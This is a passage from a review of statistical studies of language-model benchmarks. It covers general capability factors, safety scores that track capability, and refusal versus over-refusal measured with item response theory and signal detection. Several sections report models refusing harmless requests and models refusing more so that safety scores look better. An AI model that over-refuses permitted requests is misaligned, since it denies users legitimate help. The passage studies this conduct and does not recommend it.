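Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. Three correlated factors explained the scores best, and the researchers identified them as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling (predicting text). They concluded that ability in language models is not a single thing. However, a general factor could still explain why the three factors are correlated, and 29 models are very few for estimating the loadings of 27 tasks.

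Ilić and Gignac analyzed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. They expected to find a general ability and four narrower ones beneath it: reasoning about new problems, subject knowledge, reading, and mathematics. This four-ability structure failed because the software estimated negative variances for two of them. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted badly. They chose a bifactor model with a general factor, a narrower factor for knowledge and reading combined, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests.

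In this model the general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance in the tests, and omega hierarchical is 0.94, so almost all the variance in the total score comes from the general factor. The fit was mixed, with a CFI of 0.984 but an RMSEA of 0.089, well above the usual limit for close fit. Ilić and Gignac also arrived at the model after seeing the data, so its fit is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it. The case for a strong general factor doesn't depend much on these modeling choices, though, because all 66 correlations between tests were positive and averaged 0.73.

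Ilić and Gignac call the factor "artificial general ability" rather than general intelligence, partly because none of their tests involved spatial problems, a standard part of human intelligence tests. They also think that a model's high scores may reflect what it learned in training more than an ability to solve new problems, in which case "achievement" would be a better word. The label matters little for robustness, since either knowledge from training or problem-solving ability could help a model understand a confusing paraphrase.

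*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten newer and more varied benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming, long documents and following instructions. Parallel analysis again suggested one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

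They also found a possible exception when they gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, a puzzle in which the test-taker completes a grid of patterns. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on general benchmarks. But with ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Three of the ten also scored at about chance, so their scores are of little use for comparing them.

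### Has the general factor weakened?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance.

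This is partly because later models tend to be better at everything. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share fell to 77%, but parallel analysis still supported one factor. This correction doesn't remove the effect of model size. Developers often release a large and a small version of a model at about the same time, and the large one will usually be above the line on every test.

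The "fall" in the title is a drop in the share of variance explained by the first component, from 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to specialisation, as developers stopped relying only on larger models and more data and began to tune models for code, tools or step-by-step reasoning.

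Seven models per period is too few to be confident of this. When Krakauer shuffled the scores at random to remove any real correlation, the first component explained at least 58% of the variance in 5% of shuffles. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach full marks, their scores bunch together, which would weaken the correlations even if no developer had specialised. Krakauer had complete scores for only four models released after September 2024, on a shorter set of four benchmarks. The first component explained 64% of the variance in those scores, but four models are too few for parallel analysis.

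Krakauer also concludes that, beneath the general factor, models gain in one skill at the expense of another. Subtracting the first component from the 19 models' scores left remainders with an average correlation of −0.24, and seven of the ten correlations were negative. A simpler explanation is that the subtraction itself makes the average correlation negative, even if the skills are unrelated. All five tests have almost the same weight in the component, so subtracting it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average, and the five remainders must then add up to roughly zero for every model. If five variables with equal variances always add up to zero, their average correlation is −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

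Two of the ten correlations suggest two narrower abilities beneath the general factor. The remainders for competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at 0.59, and those for school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. However, parallel analysis did not support a second factor in any of the samples Krakauer tested.

### Six structures compared

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, had enough data to test competing structures directly. They used answers to six benchmarks from 4,287 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The benchmarks contain about 20,700 questions, too many to analyse at once, so they drew a small sample of questions from each benchmark, fitted six structures to the sample, and repeated this 400 times.

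The table gives the median results. AUC measures how well a structure predicted answers the researchers had held back. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Structure | Fit (CFI) | Prediction (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.31 | 0.90 |
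| One general ability | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| A general ability that acts through six narrower ones | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor: a general ability and six unrelated narrower ones | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Bifactor with correlated narrower abilities | 0.86 | 0.58 |

The benchmarks clearly do not measure unrelated abilities, since a structure that assumes they do fits far worse than any other. Hardy and colleagues prefer the ordinary bifactor model because it fits fairly well and predicts best. But no structure comes near the conventional CFI threshold of 0.95, and six unrelated abilities predict answers almost as well as the bifactor model. Once we know how a language model did on some questions from a benchmark, knowing its general ability adds little to our prediction for the rest.

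The evidence against six correlated abilities is also weaker than it looks. This structure can reproduce any pattern that the second-order structure in the row above can, and it needs only nine more parameters because it has 15 correlations in place of six loadings. With thousands of models in each analysis, nine extra parameters shouldn't cause enough overfitting to reduce the AUC from 0.89 to 0.55. The low figure may be due more to how the software estimated each model's abilities.

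As a further check, Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled the questions among the benchmarks. The more flexible structures could still fit well, so a good fit does not show that the benchmarks' names describe real groups of questions. The researchers also warn that bifactor models are known to exaggerate general factors in human data. Nobody has established whether they do the same with language models.

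### Size and ability

Kearns thinks the dominant factor in such studies mostly reflects model size, and proposes a structured capabilities model that includes size. In it, a language model's size helps predict its abilities, and its abilities predict its scores, with some measurement error. When Kearns fitted this to leaderboard results, the dominant factor disappeared. The structured capabilities model also fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, after adjusting for complexity, and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method that uses principal components to measure ability.

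Hardy and colleagues also found that the general factor rises with model size. After controlling for who submitted each model and how it was tuned, they estimated that a tenfold increase in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, is associated with a rise of 1.05 units in the general factor and 0.52 in the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam. The factors specific to the other four benchmarks changed by 0.13 or less in either direction, apart from sampling error.

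 The remaining benchmark, IFEval, tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and its factor changed by only −0.08.

Ilić and Gignac found a weaker correlation, 0.54, between the number of parameters and their general factor, which leaves about 70% of the factor's variance unexplained. Their tests had an average loading of 0.81 on the factor, so two typical tests correlate at about 0.66 through it. If size affects the tests only through that factor, holding size constant lowers this correlation to about 0.57, so most of the agreement between tests would be unrelated to the number of parameters.

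This probably understates the role of scale. The median model in the sample had 7.2 billion parameters, and only ten models had more than 80 billion. The relationship was also curved, with the steepest gains below 10 billion parameters, and an ordinary correlation measures curved relationships poorly. Scale also includes training data, and two models of the same size may have been trained on very different amounts of text.

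Size also differs from a nuisance such as a shared scorer. If a larger model scores higher because it understands more, removing the effect of size removes real ability. Kearns's approach helps identify which abilities differ among models of similar size, but it does not show that larger models lack a general advantage.

### Copies, similar tests and leaked answers

Anyone can retrain a released model slightly and submit it to a leaderboard as a new one. Such copies make a sample look larger than it is and give popular model families too much weight. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and used a clustering program and other checks to reduce them to 2,415. They then made two smaller samples, one of 1,599 models by judging names and sizes by hand, and one of 591 by removing models with similar names and the same number of parameters. All three samples gave very similar results, which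 is reassuring, but two copies of the same model with unrelated names could both have passed the strictest filter.

Hardy and colleagues dealt with the problem by including the contributor, roughly the person or group who submitted a model, in their analysis. Contributors accounted for about 9% of the variance in benchmark scores, compared with 4% for the models' architecture and 2% for the type of tuning. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for the largest share, 43%. The contributor's share reflects differences in training data and methods as well as copying. But the researchers adjusted for contributor only when analysing variance and size, not when comparing the six structures. Haznitrama and colleagues report no check for near-copies or for size in their factor analysis.

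Similar tests can inflate a general factor as well. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from a single benchmark, the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Their three tests of subject knowledge correlated at 0.98 to 0.99, and their tests of European and American history at 0.97. Ilić and Gignac accept that this similarity may have strengthened the factor, but say that people's scores on purely verbal tests correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, well below the models' average of 0.73.

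Part of that remaining gap exists because the models' tests are more reliable than people's. The models' tests had a median reliability of 0.97, while Ilić and Gignac think 0.75 to 0.80 is realistic for human tests. Correcting for this raises the average correlation between tests from about 0.48 to about 0.61 for people, and from 0.73 to 0.75 for models. The general factor still looks stronger in language models, but the difference is smaller than in the uncorrected figures.

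Contamination, in which a model sees test questions during training, is harder to rule out. Its effect on the correlations between scores depends on whether the same models have seen several tests. Suppose two tests measure unrelated abilities, and scores on each have a standard deviation of 10 points without contamination. If half the models have seen the answers to both tests, and this adds 20 points to both their scores, the scores will correlate at 0.5. If half the models have seen only the first test and the other half only the second, the correlation will be −0.5.

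A developer who collects training text carelessly, or tunes models to do well on public benchmarks, will probably affect many scores at once. Krakauer names overlapping training data and tuning to known benchmarks as possible causes of the general factor. Ilić and Gignac point out that developers know they should not train on the tests, but this is a weak safeguard. None of these studies measured contamination and removed its effect, so its contribution to the general factor is unknown.

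### What a robustness factor would have to show

Evidence for a separate robustness trait has to come from the correlations that remain among models of equal capability, so capability must be measured well. Suppose two robustness tests each correlate at 0.8 with true capability and have nothing else in common, so that they correlate at 0.64 with each other. If we control for capability with an exam whose reliability is 0.5, their partial correlation is 0.47, which looks like a substantial robustness trait. With a reliability of 0.9, it falls to 0.15. A single short exam is therefore not enough, and a factor based on many varied benchmarks would be a much better control.

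That capability factor should come from tests that do not measure robustness. If researchers analyze both kinds of test together and subtract the general factor, they may also subtract part of the robustness trait. The residual scores will also tend to correlate negatively, for the same arithmetical reason as in Krakauer's data, and researchers could mistake these correlations for trade-offs between kinds of robustness.

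A further requirement is that a model's scores on some robustness tests should improve our forecast of its score on a new one, beyond what we could forecast from capability and size. This should also hold for developers whose models were not in the original analysis. Otherwise, the factor may only reflect that a few developers in the sample trained their models carefully in several separate respects.

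Hardy and colleagues' IFEval results show that benchmark scores can contain a factor other than general capability. The factor specific to IFEval barely changed with model size, but it was 1.82 units higher in models that use a chat template, the formatting that separates a user's messages from the model's replies. The same models were 1.03 units lower on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Developers' choices after the main training can therefore be associated with a large difference in one ability and an opposite difference in another. But each factor comes from a single benchmark, so the IFEval factor could reflect a general ability to follow instructions or only familiarity with that benchmark's format. A robustness factor would be open to the same doubt unless it appeared across several benchmarks with different formats and scorers.

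## Comparing model rankings across many safety benchmarks

Because general capability influences so many scores, an obvious check on a safety benchmark is whether more capable models do better on it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran this check on dozens of benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, which is easy to do when the two scores rise together.

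### Safety scores and general capability

Ren and colleagues collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. The first principal component accounted for 71% of the variance, and they used each model's value on it as a capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and each safety test, with every safety test scored so that higher meant safer. They counted correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average.

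The table gives a selection of their results.

| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Sound inferences on examples chosen to fool earlier models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| AdvGLUE | Right answers despite typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences | 0.66 |
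| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| GCG jailbreaks | Refusing despite a computer-generated string added to the request | −0.28 |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing despite jailbreak templates that people wrote | −0.31 |
| TAP jailbreaks | Refusing requests that another language model has disguised | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
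| WMDP, biology | Not knowing facts that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly track capability. They recommended that makers of new safety benchmarks report how strongly scores correlate with capability, and look for properties that do not improve simply because models get stronger. They argued that intuition is a poor guide to which benchmarks will track capability. For example, AdvGLUE and the jailbreak tests both use hostile inputs, but only AdvGLUE scores rise with capability.

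The AdvGLUE result is weaker evidence about robustness than it looks, because the score is accuracy on altered questions, which depends heavily on how well a model does on the original ones. A model that drops from 90% to 80% scores higher than a steadier one that stays at 70%. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the unaltered versions of the same tasks correlated with capability at 0.62, so the alterations barely changed the correlation. To show that more capable models are more consistent, one would need to compare each model's answers before and after the alterations.

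The formula used to compute a safety score can determine whether the score correlates with capability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is therefore perfectly calibrated, as is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Lower is better, so the more accurate model scores better even though both are perfectly calibrated. Among the chat models, calibration measured by the Brier score had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy. The correlation was only 0.20 when calibration was measured in a way that leaves accuracy out.

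The negative correlations for jailbreaks are uncertain. Even if the 26 models were independent, a correlation of −0.31 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.63 to 0.09. But the models came from only eight developers, and eight of the models were different sizes of Qwen 1.5. Correlations from small samples can also disappear as researchers add models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), two measures of safety in AI agents correlated at −0.64 among seven models and at 0.02 among 18.

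A low correlation with capability can mean that a test measures a distinct safety trait, or that its scores are mostly noise. Checking whether its scores correlate with those of other tests of the same property can help distinguish the two.

### Grouping 56 benchmarks

Desai and colleagues compared model rankings in September 2026, starting with 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks. Benchmark makers describe their aims inconsistently, so the researchers took a short description from the paper that introduced each benchmark and grouped similar descriptions under one concept. Where they could, they used the categories of HELM, an earlier large evaluation project. The capability concepts were reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The safety concepts were refusal, over-refusal, bias, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour, and safety detection, which means judging whether content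 is safe.

These groups are broad. The refusal group includes both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, and the unsafe behaviour group combines WMDP with tests of sycophancy and of attitudes that might make an advanced AI dangerous. No group covers prompt injection or consistency under rewording, so the study cannot test directly for a factor common to every kind of robustness. It can test the narrower claim that tests of the same safety concept agree with each other.

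The 53 models came from 31 families, and the open ones ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered up to 1,000 questions per benchmark. Desai and colleagues dropped eight benchmarks, leaving 48. On four of the eight, the best model was so close to the median that the ranking meant little. On the other four, three models ranked differently than in HELM, and the outputs showed that formatting caused this. For example, the instructions for bAbI, a set of simple puzzles, asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed a two-word answer such as "west north". Of the 53 models, 47 got all 52 wrong.

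The HELM check used only three models, which is enough to expose a large failure but not a small one, and only one of the 14 benchmarks that the two projects shared was a safety test. The check therefore removed faulty capability tests but could hardly catch faulty safety tests. This may have made capability tests look more consistent than safety tests.

### How well tests of the same concept agree

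Capability tests agreed with one another much better than safety tests did, and the average correlation between tests of the same concept was 0.29 higher for capability. Within refusal, bias and safety detection, the correlations varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. The difference between capability and safety was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so older, weaker models do not explain it. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports similar disagreement between safety tests of small language models, some of which did well on one set of tests and ranked much lower on another.

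Poor tests do not explain all of this disagreement. The safety detection group contains only three benchmarks, which give just three correlations. Civil Comments is about rude or disrespectful comments, while Aegis covers unsafe content more generally. Bias tests can even reward opposite behaviour, since one in the sample gives credit for treating groups differently when the context calls for it and another, DecodingTrust-Fair, penalises any difference between groups.

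The researchers also applied their test of whether one trait or two better predicts hidden answers to individual questions. Using two traits instead of one raised the AUC by an average of 0.012 for pairs of capability tests of the same concept and 0.032 for pairs of safety tests of the same concept. Both gains are small, but the larger gain for safety tests is consistent with the rankings. The confidence intervals are very narrow (0.0319 to 0.0326 for safety) because Desai and colleagues resampled questions and not models, so the intervals do not show how much the result would change with a different set of models.

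Refusal tests look more alike on this measure than safety tests in general, with a gain of 0.021. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench also agreed closely in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. The weak agreement among refusal tests may therefore come partly from a few unusual tests, rather than from the tests having nothing in common.

Capability tests agreed widely with one another. Leaving out summarisation, two tests of the same capability correlated no more strongly than two tests of different capabilities. The same pattern appeared in the answers to individual questions. Giving the two tests in a pair separate traits raised the AUC by 0.016 for two reasoning tests and by 0.011 for a reasoning test and a knowledge test. We would expect this from the strong general factor found in earlier studies.

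Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more strongly with capability tests than with tests of other safety concepts, regardless of whether the correlations were positive or negative. The average difference was 0.04, so this only weakly supports Ren and colleagues' conclusion. The evidence is stronger for ethics. Treating an ethics test and a capability test as measures of separate traits improved predictions by only 0.012, the same as for two capability tests.

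Refusals complicate the link between capability and unsafe behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions, and Desai and colleagues scored refusals as wrong answers. A low score can therefore mean either that a model lacks dangerous knowledge or that it refused to answer.

### Refusal against over-refusal

Refusal and over-refusal tests had an average correlation of −0.42, with both scored so that higher is better. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports the same pattern. A general safety factor should raise both scores, so a negative correlation is more direct evidence against one than a weak correlation would be.

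However, the negative correlation does not mean that models have no shared ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose d is this ability and s is refusal strictness, and

refusal score = d + s

over-refusal score = d − s

If d and s are unrelated and there is no error, the two scores correlate at (V_d − V_s) / (V_d + V_s), where V_d and V_s are the variances of d and s. A correlation of −0.42 then means that the variance in strictness is about 2.4 times the variance in ability. Models could therefore differ in an ability that affects both scores, and the scores would still correlate negatively because the models differ more in strictness.

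Using separate traits for refusal and over-refusal improved predictions by 0.062, more than for any other pair of concepts. This does not show that the two are unrelated. The single-trait model assumes that a higher trait value improves a language model's chances on both tests, so it would also fail if one trait, strictness, raised one score and lowered the other. Desai and colleagues avoided this problem by reversing the safety scores when they compared privacy and unsafe behaviour with capability, but they do not describe doing so for over-refusal. Repeating the comparison with the over-refusal scores reversed would show whether strictness alone accounts for most of the answers.

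### Bias tests that may measure something else

Desai and colleagues suspected that two of the bias tests belonged under a concept other than bias. For each test, they averaged the absolute values of its correlations with the suspected concept and subtracted the same average for bias. A positive result means that the test is closer to the suspected concept than to bias.

The result was 0.15 for BBQ accuracy compared with reasoning (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23) and 0.14 for DecodingTrust-Fair compared with knowledge (0.05 to 0.24). As a check, moving OR-Bench from over-refusal to each of three capability concepts was also tested. The results were between −0.62 and −0.52, so the method does not assign every safety test to capability.

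In DecodingTrust-Fair, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from facts that include race and gender. The model scores worse if it predicts high incomes more often for one group than for another. A model that has learned more about real inequality may therefore do worse, and scores on the test did correlate negatively with scores on knowledge tests. Whether using that knowledge counts as bias depends on the definition of fairness, so the correlation does not show that the test is invalid.

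The case is stronger for BBQ than for DecodingTrust-Fair because the hypothesis came from other data. Burnell and colleagues had already found in 2023 that BBQ loaded on a reasoning factor. For DecodingTrust-Fair, the researchers noticed its strong correlations with knowledge and then tested them on the same results, which makes a positive finding more likely. Bias benchmarks also agree so poorly with one another that even moderate correlations with another concept can make either one look misplaced.

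BBQ includes ambiguous questions, such as the one about Maria and John at the gym, where the text does not contain the answer, and disambiguated questions, where it does. Ren and colleagues analysed the two separately and found that scores on disambiguated questions correlated with capability at 0.77, while scores on ambiguous questions correlated at −0.37. Desai and colleagues averaged accuracy over both kinds, so the disambiguated questions could account for much of the link between BBQ and reasoning. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), a method for auditing individual questions, also treats BBQ as partly a test of reasoning from evidence.

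This matters because developers rely on BBQ. According to Desai and colleagues, it was the only bias benchmark OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 and the only one Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. A new model could score better because it reads more closely, without treating people any differently.

### Shared concept or shared format

Desai and colleagues found that bias scores from the same benchmark for different groups correlated 0.72 higher on average than scores from different benchmarks for the same group. If the tests measured gender bias and racial bias as such, two different tests of gender bias should agree better than one benchmark's gender and race scores. Scores from the same benchmark could agree because they share a method, or because they share a definition of bias, which differs between benchmarks.

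To measure the influence of format more generally, they took the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal and tried to predict how strongly each pair would correlate:

ρᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁Cᵢⱼ + β₂Fᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the model rankings on benchmarks i and j. Cᵢⱼ indicates whether the two benchmarks share a concept, Fᵢⱼ indicates whether they share a score format, and eᵢⱼ is error. β₁ measures how strongly a shared concept predicts agreement when format is held constant, and β₂ measures how strongly a shared format predicts it when concept is held constant.

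They ran the regression twice. The first grouped the tests into three formats: multiple choice, free answers checked against a key, and free answers scored by a judge model. The second grouped them into judge-scored tests and all others.

| Formats distinguished | Shared concept (β₁) | Shared format (β₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.138 | 0.275 |
| Judge-scored or not | −0.058 | 0.526 |

In the first version, a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks' model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. In the second, a shared concept did not predict agreement. Method variance, in which rankings depend partly on how a benchmark tests models and not only on what it tests, would produce this pattern.

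But the regression can barely separate the effect of format from that of concept, because the two nearly coincide in these data. Nine of the ten refusal benchmarks use a judge, and none of the ten reasoning and comprehension benchmarks does. With only two formats, 155 of the 190 benchmark pairs share both concept and format or share neither, so they cannot help separate the two effects.

The second regression therefore depends on the other 35 pairs. Sixteen of them pair a reasoning test with a comprehension test. The two tests probably agree because capability tests generally do, but the regression counts their agreement as an effect of format, since neither test uses a judge. This may be why the coefficient for shared concept fell to about zero.

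The remaining 19 pairs all involve the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench. It asks the model to choose between two options, whereas the other refusal tests check whether the model refuses. A model might recognise the safer option and still comply with a harmful request, so changing the format may also have changed what the test measures. Its rankings correlated at about 0.5 with those of two reasoning tests, but allowing for separate traits improved predictions by 0.030 and 0.035, about twice as much as is typical for a safety test paired with a capability test. Models can rank similarly on two tests even when different traits determine their answers.

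The p-value for shared format, below 0.0001, also needs caution. It comes from a partial Mantel test, which shuffles the benchmarks many times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a coefficient at least as large. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, showed that this method can give far too many false positives when nearby data points resemble one another. Shuffling destroys that resemblance as well as any link between the variables, so chance associations can look significant. In simulations with 50 locations and strong resemblance between neighbours, the false positive rate was 25% to 40% instead of the intended 5%. Some of the 20 benchmarks are also closely related (two come from SG-Bench, for example, and two from XSafety), so the true p-value could be much larger.

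Desai and colleagues used the same judge, Qwen3-30B, for several benchmarks, and its quirks might have made the benchmarks' rankings agree. This method effect looks unlikely, because the difference between the two coefficients in the second regression stayed at 0.58 when they rescored four of these benchmarks with Llama-3.3-70B. The two judges could still share a bias, and the researchers did not replace the specialised judges that other benchmarks use. Experiments that apply several scorers to the same models test this better. In one such experiment, with 13 models, *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that changing the test conditions moved middle-ranked models the most.

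### Noise, capability and longer tasks

Desai and colleagues ran every model at temperature 1, where a model chooses its words partly at random, because some of OpenAI's reasoning models allow no other temperature. On a test of 1,000 right-or-wrong questions, this randomness adds a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points to a model's score. Their MATH sample had only 30 questions, so the standard error could be as high as 9 points. Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B both scored 10% on it, although HELM had scored the untuned versions at 11% and 26%. Such noise weakens correlations, especially between short tests, so the tests of some concepts may correlate with each other more strongly than these results suggest.

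The researchers also did not remove the effect of general capability before comparing the tests, so capability could account for some of the agreement between them. It could also hide agreement: if capability helps models on one refusal test and hurts them on another, the two tests could correlate weakly even though both depend on the same tendency to refuse. Desai and colleagues suggest that future work subtract the first principal component of all the benchmarks. Subtracting a score like Ren and colleagues', which comes from capability tests alone, would be safer.

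Finally, every test in the study consists of a single exchange, a format Yu and colleagues found in 68% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed. But many models now work as agents that read files, use tools and take a series of actions. A model that refuses to describe an attack might still carry one out step by step.

Rankings do not seem to agree any better on longer tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks covering harmful requests, prompt injection and breaking rules to reach a goal. It measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four random rankings. W was 0.10, equivalent to an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks. Twelve models are too few to show that the benchmarks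 really conflict, but a strong general trait behind all four should have produced a clearly positive correlation.

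## Statistical models fitted to individual safety questions

Model rankings cannot show whether the questions inside a single benchmark all measure the same thing. Item response models make it possible to check.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted a one-trait statistical model separately to each of six safety benchmarks. Ranking the language models by their estimated trait gave almost the same order as ranking them by their percentage of safe answers, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.97. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 questions, six questions chosen to suit each language model gave a ranking that correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from the full benchmark.

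The method assumes that each benchmark measures a single trait, so these results do not show that any of them does. The trait estimate is close to a weighted count of safe answers, so it would resemble the plain count even if the questions measured several things. Spagliardi and colleagues accept that safety may not be a single trait, and point out that a model might refuse direct harmful requests but still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

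### Eight benchmarks and three factors

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested the number of traits directly. It gave 192 chat models eight benchmarks: five of harmful requests, one of harmless requests that look harmful (OR-Bench-Hard), one of health questions where the harm depends on context (Health-ORSC), and one of common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). It dropped the questions on which every model got the same score, which left 5,067.

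They then fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave every language model eight trait estimates. Next, they ran a factor analysis on the correlations between those estimates, using the 134 models that had a valid score on every question.

A single factor explained 47% of the variance but fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32 against a usual limit of 0.06. Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88, below the usual threshold of 0.95. Three factors explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97.

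The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (a test of whether refusals survive changes of style) load on refusal strictness in one direction, and OR-Bench-Hard loads on it in the other. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer (a set of harmful requests) load on truthfulness. AdvBench and Health-ORSC load on contextual harm. Strictness correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm but at only 0.01 with truthfulness, which is strong evidence against a general safety factor that raises all three.

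The three-factor solution is less secure than its fit suggests. Eight benchmarks give 28 correlations, and a three-factor model has 21 free parameters to match them, which leaves only seven degrees of freedom to test it. Two of the factors are based on only two benchmarks each. AHB and TruthfulQA correlate at −0.56, although they belong to factors that are supposed to be unrelated, so at least one of them must also depend on something outside its own factor.

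The two-step method assumes that each question depends on only one trait. To check this, the researchers fitted the multidimensional model directly to individual questions and let every question depend on every trait. They held back a fifth of the language models at a time and calculated the probability that the fitted model assigned to the held-back models' answers. The table gives the geometric mean of these probabilities per answer. The BIC measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower is better.

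| Number of traits | Typical probability given to the actual answer | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0% | 582,104 |
| 2 | 67.4% | 570,869 |
| 3 | 68.1% | 573,025 |
| 4 | 68.4% | 582,976 |

Adding a second trait helps most, a third helps about half as much, and a fourth adds little. The BIC favours two traits. Because the criteria disagree, the researchers treat only "at least two latent abilities" as a robust conclusion. In their post introducing *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, they say that they "eyeballed" the factor names and that the names need more validation.

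Strictness is the best supported of the three factors. Even in a statistical model with only one trait, HarmBench loaded on that trait at 0.92, SORRY-Bench at 0.90 and OR-Bench-Hard at −0.64.

The choice of models is another reason for doubt. Alibaba alone made 36 of the 192, which means many of the held-back models were closely related to models used for fitting. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn more generally that these methods were designed for human testing, and that benchmark data often depart from its conditions.

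### Averaging tests that oppose each other

An average of several safety benchmarks can conceal how strict a model is. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* shows this with HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, which have an average correlation of −0.18 when scored in their usual directions. The researchers chose 25 questions adaptively for each model and used them to estimate how the models would rank on the average of the three full benchmarks. The estimated ranking correlated with the full one at 0.79. The researchers then reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that refusing more raised all three scores, and kept the questions and answers the same. The average correlation between the benchmarks rose to 0.78, and the correlation between the two rankings rose to 0.96.

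This is because opposing scores cancel out. The plain average of the three standardised scores has a variance of only 0.21, compared with 0.85 when OR-Bench-Hard is reversed. Models differ so little on the plain average that small errors can change their order.

The cancellation is complete when we average one refusal test and one over-refusal test with equal variances. The average is then uncorrelated with the difference between the two scores, which shows strictness. In the group of three, two tests reward refusing and one penalises it, so the plain average still correlates at 0.73 with the reversed average. A developer could therefore raise the plain average by making a model refuse more of everything.

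Reversing the over-refusal test does not produce a better safety score, though, because a model that refused every request would get the highest score. Suppose again that a refusal score is d + s and an over-refusal score is d − s, where d is the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and s is strictness. Adding the scores cancels s, but reversing the over-refusal test amounts to subtracting its score, which cancels d instead. The reversed average is easy to recover because models differ greatly in strictness, but a hospital choosing a chatbot probably cares more about d.

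### Separating strictness from judgement

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured the two separately. They used signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people detect something from how readily they report it. If H is the share of harmful requests a model refuses and F is the share of harmless requests it refuses, then

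d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily. For example, a model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. A second model that refuses 93% of harmful requests and 31% of harmless ones also has a d′ of about 2, but its c is −0.5. The second model looks safer on a benchmark of harmful requests only because it refuses more readily.

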